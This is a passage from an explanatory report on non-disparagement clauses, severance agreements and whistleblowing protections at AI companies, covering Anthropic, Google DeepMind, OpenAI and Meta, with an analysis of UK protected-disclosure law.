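The campaign asks for less than the Right to Warn letter did. A company can publish its policy without changing it, and AIWI's *AI Companies* argues that such policies contain no trade secrets. Publication would let job applicants compare protections before signing a contract, and let lawyers point out weaknesses before anyone relied on those protections. It might also help current staff, since many people AIWI interviewed at AI companies did not know about or understand their employer's reporting system. One respondent to AIWI's anonymous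 survey felt uncomfortable even asking. People who answer a whistleblowing group's questions may be unusually distrustful, so their answers do not show how common these problems are.

Some companies have deliberately kept their whistleblowing policies private. In the Future of Life Institute's survey, *Indicator Whistleblowing policies* (2025), xAI said it had a policy but did not make it public. According to Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?*, AIWI received a cease-and-desist letter over its campaign from an AI company it did not name. By January 2026, Anthropic had released a policy for reporting breaches of its Responsible Scaling Policy, its rules for managing dangerous AI, while AIWI still listed the policies of xAI, Google DeepMind and Meta as unpublished.

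AIWI also wants companies to publish evidence of how their systems work in practice, such as the number of reports, the share of whistleblowers who later left and the number of retaliation complaints. None of the six companies it tracked had done this by mid-2026. OpenAI employees can therefore read how the Integrity Line is supposed to work, but there are no published figures on what happened to the people who used it.

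## Anthropic's severance agreements and its later commitment

Within weeks of the Right to Warn letter, Anthropic faced similar complaints. In mid-2024 Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, wrote there that he had private information about Anthropic's contracts and was confident the company had offered at least one employee a significant financial incentive to promise never to say anything bad about it, or anything that might hurt its business, and never to tell anyone about the promise. He knew of no case in which Anthropic had withheld vested equity, but he thought the effect on public discussion was similarly bad.

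### McCandlish's reply

Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, answered on LessWrong in early July. His forum account was new, but another co-founder, Jack Clark, confirmed on Twitter that the answer was the company's official position. McCandlish wrote that Anthropic had included non-disparagement terms by default in its severance agreements, and in some employment contracts outside the US, but had never tied them to vested equity. The company had since decided that using the terms routinely conflicted with its mission, and had been removing them from its standard agreements since 1 June, about two weeks after Piper's first report on OpenAI.

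He also told people who had already signed that they could say so publicly, and that Anthropic would not enforce the clause against anyone who wanted to raise concerns about safety at the company. The promise not to enforce the clause did not cover criticism on other subjects, such as Anthropic's lobbying or its treatment of staff. One former employee asked whether the company still meant to enforce the clause for everything except safety, and later reported that Anthropic had released them from the whole agreement. It remained unclear whether Anthropic would release others. McCandlish told people with concerns about an agreement to email the personnel department, so they had to come forward individually, as OpenAI's former staff had at first.

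In a second comment, McCandlish added that Anthropic would continue to honour its own non-disparagement and non-disclosure obligations, such as those in mutual agreements. OpenAI had excluded people with mutual clauses from its release. McCandlish's exception seems narrower, because it concerned what Anthropic owed to others, and he had just written that "everyone" could talk about having signed. A former employee with a mutual agreement could reasonably have taken "everyone" to include them, though a cautious one would still have asked first, since revealing the agreement would also reveal Anthropic's side of it.

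### Whether the agreements were secret

McCandlish said he regretted that some earlier agreements had been "unclear" about whether signers could mention them. Habryka replied that this looked like a lie, because the agreements he had seen plainly forbade it. A researcher who had left Anthropic in mid-2022 supported Habryka's account, saying their own agreement had very explicitly barred them from discussing its existence or terms.

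McCandlish then wrote, "We're not claiming that Anthropic never offered a confidential non-disparagement agreement." Habryka asked him to say outright that the company had done so and complained that the double negative did not answer the question.

Habryka was right that the first statement was misleading. Most readers would have concluded that no agreement clearly required secrecy, and at least one did. This does not mean McCandlish was lying. The researcher from 2022 thought McCandlish might not have known about their agreement, which is plausible for a co-founder who did not handle severance paperwork. The second comment is close to an admission, since a company that had never used such agreements would have denied using them.

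In his comments, McCandlish did not say how many people had signed. The researcher from 2022 did not think they were the person Habryka had in mind, so at least two people had probably signed. Another employee, who left in mid-2023, said Anthropic had not offered them such an agreement. That fits a policy of attaching the clause to severance, which companies usually offer to people they dismiss or lay off rather than to people who resign.

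Another commenter objected to the timing of Anthropic's announcement. Anthropic had begun to change its contracts by the start of June but did not announce this until Habryka made his accusation. The delay mattered because, until McCandlish's reply, people under secret agreements could not safely reveal that they had signed them.

### Extra severance and vested equity

An Anthropic employee who refused to sign lost severance pay they had not yet earned, whereas an OpenAI employee who refused risked losing equity they had already earned. One startup founder in the LessWrong discussion estimated that a typical severance offer was worth a few weeks' or months' salary. Most people can turn that down more easily than equity worth millions, though someone who has just lost their job may not feel they have much choice.

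The founder also said that both severance templates he had received for his own company, one from an investor and one from a law firm, combined a non-disparagement clause with a secrecy term. He thought companies want the secrecy mainly to stop other employees from learning how much severance someone got and demanding the same. Anthropic's terms therefore probably came from legal boilerplate. That is a weaker excuse for Anthropic than for most startups, because the company presented itself as unusually careful about safety and, as Habryka noted, as answerable to its own employees.

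Anthropic's fairer bargain may also have had a better chance of surviving in court, because the company could point to the severance money as what it gave people in return for their silence. OpenAI had trouble explaining what it gave in return, since people already held their units. An Anthropic clause with no exceptions would have silenced anyone who signed it as thoroughly as OpenAI's.

The contracts outside the US do not fit this comparison. The clause was part of the employment contract, so a new recruit who refused it would have had to give up the job rather than just a severance payment.

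A commenter suggested a narrower agreement for companies worried about a dismissed employee's complaints. The company would pay the employee not to complain about the dismissal, but the employee could tell people about the agreement and criticise the company years later using public information. This would cover most of what an employer can reasonably want.

### The McLaren Macomb decision

More than a year before the dispute over Anthropic, the National Labor Relations Board ruled against severance offers that combined a broad ban on criticism with a confidentiality requirement. The case concerned McLaren Macomb, a Michigan hospital that had offered these agreements to employees it was laying off. The law firm WSGR reproduced both clauses in a March 2023 client alert.

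The non-disparagement clause prohibited employees from making statements to the hospital's staff or the public that "could disparage or harm the image of Employer". The ban had no end date and also protected the hospital's affiliates and their officers, directors, employees and agents. The confidentiality clause barred employees from disclosing the agreement's terms to anyone except a spouse or a professional adviser, unless a court or agency compelled them to.

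The Board decided the case under Section 7 of the National Labor Relations Act, which protects employees who act together over their working conditions. It held that the hospital had broken the law merely by offering the agreement, "regardless of the surrounding circumstances", including whether an employee signed or the hospital ever tried to enforce the clauses. The Board reasoned that making severance conditional on giving up rights the Act guarantees is coercive in itself.

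The non-disparagement clause could deter former employees from complaining to the media about their working conditions, helping colleagues who still worked at the company, or cooperating with a Board investigation. The confidentiality clause could stop them from telling the Board that the agreement was unlawful, or from discussing it with former co-workers who might soon have to decide whether to sign one. Habryka had a similar objection to secret agreements at AI companies, but he was more worried about what the public would not learn.

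The Board did not prohibit all such clauses. WSGR advised employers to narrow them but noted that the Board had not explained how to write a lawful one.

The decision leaves a large gap at AI companies because the Act generally does not protect supervisors, broadly defined as people with real authority to hire, discipline or direct others. A research engineer with no direct reports is probably covered, but the head of a safety team probably is not, and team leaders often know the most about why a company launched a model. WSGR warned that the Board might still examine a supervisor's agreement if the agreement stopped them from helping other employees exercise their rights.

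Courts have not fully settled whether the Board was right. In September 2024, the federal appeals court for the Sixth Circuit upheld the order against the hospital. It found that the offers were unlawful even under the Board's earlier, more lenient test, so it did not rule on the new one. In February 2025, the Board's acting general counsel, who decides which cases to prosecute, withdrew a predecessor's memo that had interpreted the decision broadly. The withdrawal made enforcement less likely but did not change the precedent, which still stood in June 2026.

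If Anthropic's agreements matched Habryka's description, they were much like the hospital's, and the company would have had difficulty defending any that it offered to non-supervisory staff in the US. But employees normally have only six months to file a charge, so someone who signed in 2022 would probably have been too late by the time the terms became public. If someone had filed in time and the Board had struck out the whole non-disparagement clause, it would no longer have stopped them from criticising Anthropic's safety work as well as its working conditions.

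### The written commitment

Anthropic turned part of McCandlish's statement into a formal policy three months later. In version 2.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, effective 15 October 2024, the company promised not to impose non-disparagement obligations that "could impede or discourage" employees, job candidates or former employees from publicly voicing concerns about its safety. Any non-disparagement clause it offers must leave people free to raise safety concerns and to disclose that the clause exists.

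The commitment appears to have begun with version 2.0. Anthropic's changelog for that version mentions new internal governance measures. The first version, from September 2023, probably did not include the commitment, because the company's standard severance agreements at the time would have violated it.

Anthropic kept the wording in version 2.2, of May 2025. In version 3.0, the comprehensive rewrite of February 2026, Anthropic moved the two sentences to the governance section without changing them. They were still there in version 3.4, adopted on 8 July 2026.

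The commitment still lets Anthropic ban criticism that has nothing to do with safety. The passage does not define a safety concern, so someone who thinks the company misled the public about its lobbying might not know whether they may say so. People who sign an agreement may reveal that a clause exists, but Anthropic did not promise that they could reveal its terms or how much they were paid. The passage does not mention vested equity, which the Right to Warn signers had wanted companies to leave alone. The commitment also leaves confidentiality agreements in force.

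### How much a revocable policy is worth

Anthropic can change its Responsible Scaling Policy on its own, whereas changing a signed severance agreement requires the other person's consent. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees the policy, propose changes. The board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body with a role in Anthropic's governance. Version 2.0 required the company to publish changes before they took effect. Since version 3.0, it may publish them on the day they take effect, so employees might get no warning.

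Anthropic has used this power on much more important promises. In version 2.0 of the policy, it promised to pause training if a new model needed stronger security than it had in place. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, called the February 2026 rewrite the policy's most significant update yet. Under the new version, Anthropic commits to delaying development only in certain competitive situations, such as when it has a significant lead. In July 2026, Anthropic made a smaller change to a promise listed near the one on non-disparagement. It had promised to share unredacted reports on its models' risks with all staff who had regular clearance. It now has to share them with at least 200 employees, while the rest receive a version with minimal redactions.

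This record is a reason not to treat Anthropic's commitment on non-disparagement as permanent, but the commitment still has some practical value. It protects signers best when Anthropic writes it into the contract, because a severance agreement with a carve-out for safety concerns keeps that carve-out even if the company later drops the policy. Without a carve-out, a signer could argue that Anthropic had publicly waived its right to enforce the clause against safety criticism. That argument would be harder to win, especially if the agreement replaced all earlier promises, as many contracts do.

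People who signed before October 2024 are in a weaker position. The policy mostly concerns future agreements, although its reference to former employees could be read to cover enforcement of old clauses. Unless Anthropic released them individually, these earlier signers depend largely on McCandlish's forum comments.

Under the policy, a current employee who saw a severance template without the carve-out could also report it anonymously as a breach. In 2024 such reports went by default to the Responsible Scaling Officer, who was then McCandlish. Since version 3.0, staff can instead take a report to at least one executive who does not work under that officer, and the board receives quarterly updates on reports. In March, Anthropic (2026) also published a revised reporting policy that lets employees ask informally whether something might be a violation. These measures do not give former employees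 a right to sue, but they make it harder for the company to reintroduce the old clause unnoticed.

### Jacob Coxon's resignation

In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a researcher, resigned from Anthropic and criticised it in posts on X that attracted more than 100 million views. According to Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all' gave up*, he had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic on pretraining, the first and largest stage of training a model. He wrote that "neither company is acting responsibly" and that they were gambling with people's lives.

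Mills (2026), in the Axios report *Scoop*, described Coxon as having given up his equity to leave. This differed from the sacrifice Daniel Kokotajlo expected to make at OpenAI. Anthropic's staff must stay six months before any equity vests, and Coxon left after four, so none of his had vested. He would have lost it even if he had said nothing when he left.

Coxon's case is therefore weak evidence of what Anthropic asks of departing staff. He had no vested Anthropic equity for the company to threaten, and people who resign often receive no severance offer. Mint's account does not mention an exit agreement. Coxon's open attacks on the company are consistent with Anthropic keeping its promise, but they would also be expected if he had never signed anything on leaving. The case of someone who accepted severance from Anthropic after October 2024 and then criticised its safety work would be a better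 test.

Coxon's case may be better evidence about OpenAI. He still holds equity there, according to Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Whistleblower Jacob Coxon Says He Quit Before Equity Vested*, but he criticised both companies. Under OpenAI's old exit papers, he could have lost his units for that. He was evidently willing to take whatever risk remained, though it is too early to tell how OpenAI will treat him in future equity sales.

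Coxon told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to beat competitors, but that he worried about what the pressure to race would lead to. His warnings were mostly general, so they did not show how Anthropic would respond to someone who disclosed confidential evidence.

Criticism also came from inside the company. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied publicly that Coxon was correct and that Anthropic had no plan yet. Because Hubinger still worked there, his reply is better evidence of what Anthropic tolerates from senior staff than of its exit terms. A junior employee might feel less safe making the same criticism.

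Anthropic's staff may soon depend less on the company to sell their shares. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) notes that by late October 2026 the company had filed an S-1, the document submitted to the SEC before offering shares to the public. If the offering goes ahead, former employees should be able to sell vested shares on a stock exchange, usually after a waiting period, without an invitation to a tender offer. Anthropic would then have much less opportunity to pressure critics in the way OpenAI's former staff had feared.

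## Google DeepMind's lifetime ban on criticism

Some British staff of Google DeepMind, Google's AI division, had promised never to criticise the company, even after leaving. They made the promise at hiring or during their employment, not in exit agreements like those at OpenAI and Anthropic. Two researchers who had resigned over Google's military work made the clause public in October 2026.

The dispute over that work had begun months earlier. In April, about 600 employees signed a petition against classified military work, according to Financial Express' *Google DeepMind staff resign over AI deals with US military*. Google nevertheless agreed to let the Pentagon use its models in classified settings for "any lawful government purpose". In May, British staff began campaigning to form a union, which would be the first at a frontier AI lab according to Nolan's (2026) *UK-based Google DeepMind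 workers vote to unionize over military AI contracts*.

### How the clause came out

Andreas Kirsch, a senior research scientist, says he made a formal protected disclosure in September complaining about the clause, and that nothing changed. He resigned in early October. He told the BBC that Google's oversight was "not sufficient or meaningful enough" for deploying AI safely in military and classified settings.

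Sofia Liguori, a research engineer in London, had spent three years at the company. HR NEWS, in *The DeepMind Engineer Who Quit Over Gaza*, described her project, which used machine learning to route power through electricity grids. Her last day was 20 October, according to Virgilio's *Italiana Sofia Liguori lascia Google Deepmind per l'uso dell'AI in campo militare* (2026). The next day the BBC published an interview in which she criticised Google despite saying, "In principle I'm not allowed to criticise Google for the duration of my life." Biddle (2026), in *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract*, stressed that she had left over current military contracts rather than speculative fears of an AI apocalypse.

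Also on 21 October, Kirsch posted on X the clause from a confidentiality agreement he had signed in 2024. He wrote that it "forbids any criticism forever" and made no exception for protected disclosures, IBTimes UK reported. Because the ban on criticism was in a confidentiality agreement, an employee could easily have mistaken the whole document for a promise to keep secrets. Deleting the ban would leave the duty of confidentiality in force.

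Liguori's interview led current staff in Britain to check their own contracts, and some found the same clause. The Washington Post reviewed one contract and interviewed two employees, who stayed anonymous because they feared reprisals. The ban in that contract had no expiry date, according to Spider's Web's *Google rozwija potężną AI. Pracownicy żądają prawa do ostrzegania*. Dozens of employees joined a discussion on an internal messaging platform, where some criticised the clause openly and others posted an emoji reading "1984", a reference to George Orwell's novel.

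On Friday 30 October, a Google executive told staff in that discussion that the company would not enforce the clause against people who left. On 3 November, a spokesperson said publicly that Google had "recently" updated its terms for new hires, which included "removing the post-termination aspect of non-disparagement clauses". On 5 November, Clubic reported that staff were still demanding that Google remove the clause from existing contracts too.

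### Differences from OpenAI's arrangement

OpenAI's ban also had no end date. The two bans differed mainly in when people accepted them and what they could lose by refusing.

OpenAI presented its ban to people who were leaving and had vested equity to lose. At Google DeepMind, many employees had to sign as a condition of being hired, according to *Google сплашва служителите си, за да не говорят за опасностите*, a report on the Bulgarian news site Actualno. Someone who refused would have lost a job offer, which is a real loss, but nothing they had already earned from the company. Google is not known to have threatened anyone's vested equity over the clause. It would also have had less power over former staff than OpenAI did, because shares in its parent company, Alphabet, trade on a stock exchange.

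Signing at hiring put Google DeepMind employees at a disadvantage, because they gave up the right to criticise the company before they knew of anything to criticise. People leaving OpenAI could consider what they had seen there when deciding whether to agree to stay silent. Google DeepMind's ban was also easy to overlook among the other hiring papers, which may be why some staff discovered it only after Liguori's interview.

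Google could argue that it gave these recruits a job in return for their promise. A Google employee who signed the clause after starting work would have a better objection, because English law normally requires each side to give something in return for a change to a contract, unless they make the change in a formal deed. It is not always clear that letting the employee keep the same job is enough.

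If Google sued a critic, it could seek damages or a court order to stop the criticism. Damages would be hard to win, because Google would have to prove that one former engineer's remarks had cost it money. Still, the losing side in English civil courts usually pays much of the winner's legal costs, and few researchers could comfortably take that risk against a company of Google's size.

There is no public record of Google enforcing the clause. Staff criticised the company while employed there. Liguori helped organise a demonstration outside the London office in February 2026 and spoke to Bloomberg by name after the Pentagon deal, according to IBTimes UK's *'Incredibly Ashamed'*. She kept her job until she resigned.

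This suggests that Google tolerated some open dissent. However, *AI engineer says Google unfairly sacked him* (Booth, 2026), published in The Guardian, reports that an AI engineer brought a legal claim in May 2026 alleging that Google had unfairly dismissed him for protesting against its work for the Israeli government. He had handed out flyers around DeepMind's London offices. His allegation concerns dismissal rather than the non-disparagement clause, but it helps explain why Liguori told the BBC that colleagues were "scared of retaliation and putting their career at risk".

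### What Google changed, and for whom

Google can remedy the clause by promising not to enforce it, leaving it out of new contracts, or amending the contracts people have already signed. By early November it had promised not to enforce the clause for people who leave, and had partly stopped including it in new contracts.

| Group | What Google had offered | What they still lacked |
|---|---|---|
| Former staff who signed the clause | An assurance that Google would not enforce it | A release or an amended contract |
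| Current staff who signed the clause | The same assurance for when they leave | An amended contract, and freedom to criticise Google while employed |
| New hires on the revised terms | No ban after they leave | Freedom to criticise Google while employed |

The assurance helps the most people immediately, because it covers everyone who has left or will leave. But Spider's Web pointed out that promising not to use a clause is different from deleting it. OpenAI's 2024 release messages had raised the same problem under California law.

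Under English law, a court can hold a company to a clear promise not to enforce a contract term if someone has relied on the promise and it would be unfair to go back on it. The term usually survives, though, and the company can sometimes start enforcing it again for future conduct by giving reasonable notice. Someone who criticised Google in November 2026 in reliance on the assurance would therefore have a good defence for that criticism, but less certainty about what they could say in 2030, under different managers.

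The executive made the promise to current staff on an internal platform, and the spokesperson's quoted statement on 3 November dealt with new hires. Kirsch and Liguori had already left, so they would have to rely on press accounts of a message addressed to other people. A letter to each former employee would put them in a stronger position.

New hires have the firmest protection after they leave, because their contracts no longer contain the lifelong part of the ban and they do not have to trust Google to keep its word. The change does not apply to a colleague who joined a few months earlier, so two people on the same team could have different rights for the rest of their lives.

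Google removed only the "post-termination aspect", so new hires are still banned from criticizing the company while they work there. Removing that restriction as well would not fully free them to criticize Google, because employees in England owe their employer a general duty of loyalty, and a company can often discipline someone for attacking it in public even without a non-disparagement clause.

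Amending existing contracts would protect the people who were still complaining in November. Google could agree a short change with each employee, or release them by deed, which binds the company under English law even if the employee gives nothing in return. The best argument for the employees' demand is that Google would lose very little by deleting the part of the clause that covers leavers if it does not intend to enforce that part.

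### What counts as a protected disclosure

British law overrides Google's terms for some disclosures. Section 43J of the Employment Rights Act 1996 voids any term in an agreement between a worker and their employer "in so far as" it would prevent a protected disclosure, whether the term is a confidentiality duty or a ban on criticism. The Act's definition of a worker includes someone whose employment has ended, so Liguori and Kirsch can rely on it too. Wilkins (2026), in *Google Staffers Say They're Being Silenced From Telling the Public the Truth*, was therefore partly wrong to call the terms a "legally-binding censorship regime".

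Because of the words "in so far as", section 43J removes only the part of the clause that would block a protected disclosure and leaves the rest in force. It applies even if the contract has no carve-out, so the missing exception that Kirsch complained about did not take away anyone's legal rights, though a reader of the clause would not learn this from it. Section 43J sets no penalty for using an overbroad term, whereas the US labour board and the SEC can act against a company merely for offering one. One employee told The Washington Post that if the clause was unenforceable, its purpose was "to basically intimidate people".

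A protected disclosure must first be a "qualifying" one under section 43B. The worker has to disclose information, and must reasonably believe both that this is in the public interest and that the information tends to show one of several listed kinds of wrongdoing or danger. They include:

- a criminal offence
- a failure to comply with a legal obligation
- danger to the health or safety of any individual
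- damage to the environment
- deliberate concealment of any of these

A worker who turns out to be mistaken can still qualify if the belief was reasonable. The wrongdoing or danger can be past, present or likely in the future, and it can be outside the UK. In *Kilraine v London Borough of Wandsworth* (2018), the Court of Appeal held that a disclosure must contain enough specific facts to be capable of showing one of the listed matters. "The company is reckless" would probably fail on its own, while "the company launched the model after it failed this test" might succeed.

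A disclosure does not qualify if making it is a crime. This could exclude some leaks of officially secret material, a serious limit for people working on classified contracts.

### Who may hear it

The conditions are much stricter when a worker discloses information outside the company. The conditions in each row of the table apply in addition to the requirements for a qualifying disclosure.

| Recipient | Further conditions |
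|---|---|
| Employer (section 43C) | None |
| Lawyer (section 43D) | The worker makes the disclosure while getting legal advice |
| Regulator on the government's list (section 43F) | The worker reasonably believes that the matter is within the regulator's remit and that the information and any allegation are substantially true |
| Press or public, ordinary route (section 43G) | The worker reasonably believes it is substantially true, is not acting for personal gain, meets one of three preconditions, and acts reasonably in all the circumstances |
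| Press or public, exceptionally serious matters (section 43H) | The worker reasonably believes it is substantially true, is not acting for personal gain, and acts reasonably in all the circumstances |

To use the ordinary route to the public, a worker must meet at least one of three conditions. They must already have reported substantially the same information to the employer or a listed regulator, reasonably believe that the employer will punish them for reporting it to either, or, if no listed regulator covers the matter, reasonably believe that the employer would conceal or destroy the evidence.

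Besides meeting one of these conditions, going public must have been reasonable. An employment tribunal considers how serious the problem is, whether it is continuing, who received the information, what the employer did about any earlier report, and whether the disclosure broke a duty of confidentiality the employer owed to someone else, such as a customer. Giving a document to one specialist journalist may therefore be reasonable even when posting it on X is not.

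The route for exceptionally serious matters does not require an earlier report. It might suit an employee who learns that a dangerous system will go into use the next day. The employee would have to judge alone whether the danger was serious enough, and might not learn whether a tribunal agreed until much later.

If a worker meets the conditions, the employer may not dismiss them or treat them badly because of the disclosure, and a tribunal can award compensation without the usual upper limit for unfair dismissal. But an engineer without a lawyer could easily misjudge whether they meet the conditions.

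Before going public, the engineer could try a listed regulator. The Health and Safety Executive, for example, covers risks to the public from people's work. MPs are also on the list and can receive disclosures on any subject that another listed body covers. An MP may be a useful choice for a warning about an AI model, which may not fall clearly within one regulator's remit.

### A warning of danger

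Suppose a London researcher learns that a model Google is about to supply to a military customer often mistakes ambulances for military vehicles. The researcher has the test results and knows that the customer plans to use the model to help choose targets. The errors could kill people, so this is information about danger to health or safety, even though those people live abroad.

Google could not use the clause to stop the researcher from reporting this internally. A report to a regulator or an MP would be protected if the subject was within the regulator's remit and the researcher reasonably believed that the account was substantially true. A report to a newspaper would normally be protected only if the researcher had first reported the results to Google or had good reason to fear reprisals. A tribunal would then consider whether Google had responded properly and whether the researcher had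 revealed more than necessary. If the disclosure met these conditions, section 43J would override both the ban on criticism and the duty of confidentiality. The researcher would lose this protection if the test results were officially secret and publishing them was a crime.

Broader warnings about AI are harder to fit into the Act. A researcher may think a future system has a one-in-ten chance of causing a catastrophe. The Employment Appeal Tribunal read "likely" to mean more probable than not in *Kraus v Penna* (2004), a case about a possible breach of a legal obligation. The researcher could answer that a one-in-ten chance of death already endangers people, which seems right in ordinary English. But they would still need to disclose facts that support the estimate, and a general prediction may contain none.

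General predictions are also the statements least likely to breach the clause, because a ban on disparaging Google does not obviously cover a warning about the whole industry. NDTV relayed the employees' complaint that their agreements stop them from speaking publicly about the possible impact of AI. But in September Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind's chairman, supported a call to slow AI development, and Clubic noted that Google staff were among more than 1,200 AI workers who in July had asked for a collective slowdown. The clause matters much more when a speaker says that Google in particular is acting dangerously.

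### Moral criticism of a military contract

Liguori, whose interview exposed the clause, told the BBC that Google's push for AI in military operations "makes me feel ashamed to work at Google". Her central complaint is a moral judgement about conduct that may be entirely legal. It reveals no crime, breach of duty or specific danger, so section 43J would probably not protect it. Former staff who make statements like this depend mainly on Google's assurance or on persuading a court that a lifelong ban on criticism is unenforceable for some other reason.

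A critic's statement can be protected if it alleges something unlawful. Liguori also told the broadcaster Democracy Now! that Google was "complicit in a genocide" in Gaza, accusing it of a grave crime. Israel strongly rejects the charge of genocide, and Google rejects the premise that its technology is being used to harm civilians. For a public statement to be protected, she would need to disclose information that tended to show the crime and reasonably believe that the information was substantially true.

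Her evidence may fall short of that. According to HR NEWS, she said she knew "for sure" that Google's Gemini models had been used in war but had no exact list of the applications they had contributed to. Repeating an accusation that others have already published might not disclose enough information either.

Kirsch's criticism is closer to a protected disclosure. IBTimes UK's *Google DeepMind Staff Break Silence on Military AI Deals* reports that he told the BBC Google apparently cannot control or block what the Pentagon does with its models. Mint's *Google DeepMind Pentagon AI contract resignations* notes that he has also argued current models are "not robust enough" for such uses. These are factual claims about an unreliable system and a supplier that cannot stop its misuse, and they could tend to show that people's lives are in danger. Kirsch would have a stronger case if he could cite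 a particular use or failed test, but those details are the most likely to be confidential or classified.

### Google's case for internal channels

Google told the BBC that it has "dedicated channels for employees to safely raise any concerns" and strict policies against retaliation, according to Financial Express. In its statement on the clause, the company said it had "always encouraged an open dialogue about safety and responsibility".

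There is a reasonable argument for raising concerns internally first. Spider's Web observed that employees are not impartial judges of their employer. They can misjudge a risk, lack the business context or simply dislike a lawful decision. A manager who hears the concern first may be able to fix the problem or correct a misunderstanding. British law encourages internal reports by making them the easiest to protect.

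But this argument supports asking employees to report internally first, not a lifetime ban on criticising the company. A former employee may no longer have access to the channels Google describes. The claim of open dialogue is also hard to reconcile with a contract that, according to Kirsch, made no exception even for legally protected disclosures.

If Kirsch's account is accurate, his experience suggests that the channels don't work well. He says he raised the clause formally in September and nothing changed. Google gave its assurance on 30 October, nine days after he and Liguori went public. The company may have started revising its terms for new hires before then, since "recently" could include September. But its promise to employees who leave came in response to a staff protest that began with a press interview.

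## How far the clauses silence people in practice

There is no public record of Google or OpenAI enforcing a non-disparagement clause against a former employee. Such a clause can still deter people from speaking (a "chilling effect"), whether or not the company would ever sue. This effect is hard to observe because outsiders can't tell whether a former employee is silent out of fear, has no complaints, or is only protecting confidential information.

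One commenter on *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI* said that good evidence of silencing would be a case where someone whose job required a judgement about OpenAI said something bland about the company, and it later emerged that they had known of something bad. They would also have to have left it out because of the non-disparagement clause, not ordinary confidentiality. Few cases are likely to meet this test, since someone would have to reveal both what the person knew and why they kept quiet.

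### What people who signed have said

Beth Barnes of METR signed OpenAI's release when she left. In a comment that Mowshowitz reprinted, she wrote that, as far as she could recall, fear of financial penalties had never affected her decisions. She was fairly sure it had not occurred to her that OpenAI could take back her equity, all of which she sold in 2023 to avoid a conflict of interest with METR's work. She had also assumed that the non-disparagement clause did not cover reasonable, factual criticism, although its text made no exception for true statements.

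Signing probably still had some effect on her, because she wanted a reputation for keeping her promises so that AI companies would trust her with confidential information. A clause that works this way doesn't depend on enforcement in court. It also restrains conscientious people most, and their criticism is what outsiders have particular reason to believe.

Barnes wrote that she and many other researchers had felt unable to share their honest criticisms of AI companies with more than a few trusted people. She thought the strongest restraints were confidentiality agreements, the companies' informal power, and researchers' wish to be neutral experts rather than campaigners. Withdrawing a non-disparagement clause leaves these restraints in place. A company can still become less keen to collaborate with a critic, apply its confidentiality rules to them more strictly, or make life harder for their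 colleagues.

Her account is more credible because it does not help her argument against non-disparagement clauses. She could easily have said that OpenAI's had frightened her. But her position was unusual, because she no longer held equity that OpenAI could threaten, and METR needs AI companies' cooperation to test their models, which may be why informal pressure mattered so much to her. Someone with most of their wealth in OpenAI units might have ranked the restraints differently.

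Jacob Hilton, who had also signed an agreement, thought that enforcing one would have made OpenAI look extremely bad, so the agreements' main effect depended on how constrained each signer felt. Some may have felt quite constrained, he wrote, while others may never have noticed the clause. He would have been surprised if people in AI policy or safety testing had felt very restricted in their official work, because those jobs already give them a reason to avoid attacking particular companies. Hilton disclosed that he still had a financial interest in OpenAI.

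Jeremy Schlatter, the former OpenAI employee from 2017, gave a clearer example of silence. He said he waited for permission before announcing his release because of the secrecy term in his old agreement, even though OpenAI was giving up its other restrictions and he had no equity to lose. The information was minor, the delay was short, and he admitted that he may have been "unusually cautious or pedantic".

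Two people who refused to sign also took the clause seriously. Daniel Kokotajlo said that he and his wife thought hard before deciding that his freedom to speak was worth more than his equity. Leopold Aschenbrenner, whom OpenAI dismissed shortly before his first equity was due to vest, said the company offered him equity worth close to $1 million if he signed its exit documents, which he refused to do. People do not usually give up such sums to avoid a promise they expect to ignore. But both men went on to criticise OpenAI, so although their cases show what avoiding the clause could cost, they don't show how many people it silenced.

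### What happened after OpenAI released people

If the clause had been the main reason former staff kept quiet, its removal in May 2024 should have led to a burst of criticism, and some criticism did follow. Jeffrey Ladish, an AI safety researcher, said he learned a great deal from former employees in the weeks after the removal. He had previously blamed social pressure for their silence during the board's attempt to remove Sam Altman in November 2023, but now thought OpenAI's agreements had been an even bigger factor. The agreements can explain only the silence of people who had already left, because current staff had not yet signed an exit agreement.

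Kelsey Piper wrote that the "overwhelming majority" of those who received an email from OpenAI releasing them from the ban on criticism made no immediate public comment. Less than two weeks after the releases began, two of the seven former OpenAI employees who signed the Right to Warn letter still did so anonymously. They may have doubted that the release was secure, or feared something other than the clause, such as losing work in a small industry.

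This suggests that Barnes was broadly right about the other restraints. The clause could still do harm, because outsiders may need only one person with the right knowledge to speak, and a clause that silences two people in a hundred could keep an important fact from the public. The comparison is also difficult because OpenAI sent its emails during a wave of resignations and hostile press coverage, which would have encouraged some people to talk even if the company had released nobody.

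A clause can also do damage without silencing anyone. One commenter imagined Alice, who works in AI policy and has secretly accepted OpenAI's terms to keep her equity in the company. Alice may truthfully swear that the agreement has never influenced her work, but the commenter thought outsiders would be unwise to believe her. Another commenter thought it unfair to accuse individuals of a serious breach of trust without evidence that the clause had affected their decisions. Both can be right, because even if Alice has behaved perfectly well, the public would need to know about her promise in order to judge her work.

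### Meta's arbitration over *Careless People*

Meta enforced a non-disparagement clause against Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former policy director at Facebook. She was not an AI researcher, and the subjects of her memoir included the conduct of the company's executives and its dealings with China. But Meta also develops AI, and her severance agreement resembled those that AI companies have used.

*Facebook Whistleblower Fights For Right To Promote Memoir* (Eslinger, 2026) reports that Wynn-Williams's 2017 agreement contained a non-disparagement clause and that Meta says she accepted a $780,000 payout. Wynn-Williams says she had no reasonable alternative because she needed to keep health insurance for herself and her two young children after a life-threatening complication in childbirth. As far as the public accounts show, she did not have to sign to keep pay she had already earned, so her bargain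 was closer to Anthropic's severance offers than to OpenAI's threat to vested equity.

Meta went to an emergency arbitrator, who can make a temporary order before the full case begins. The arbitrator issued an order in March 2025, in the week the book went on sale. It required Wynn-Williams to stop disparaging Meta and to stop "further publishing or distributing" the book, as Engadget's *Meta is trying to stop a former employee from promoting her book* reported. In a later motion to overturn the order, her lawyers, Selendy Gay (2026), described it as *ex parte*, meaning the arbitrator made it without hearing her side.

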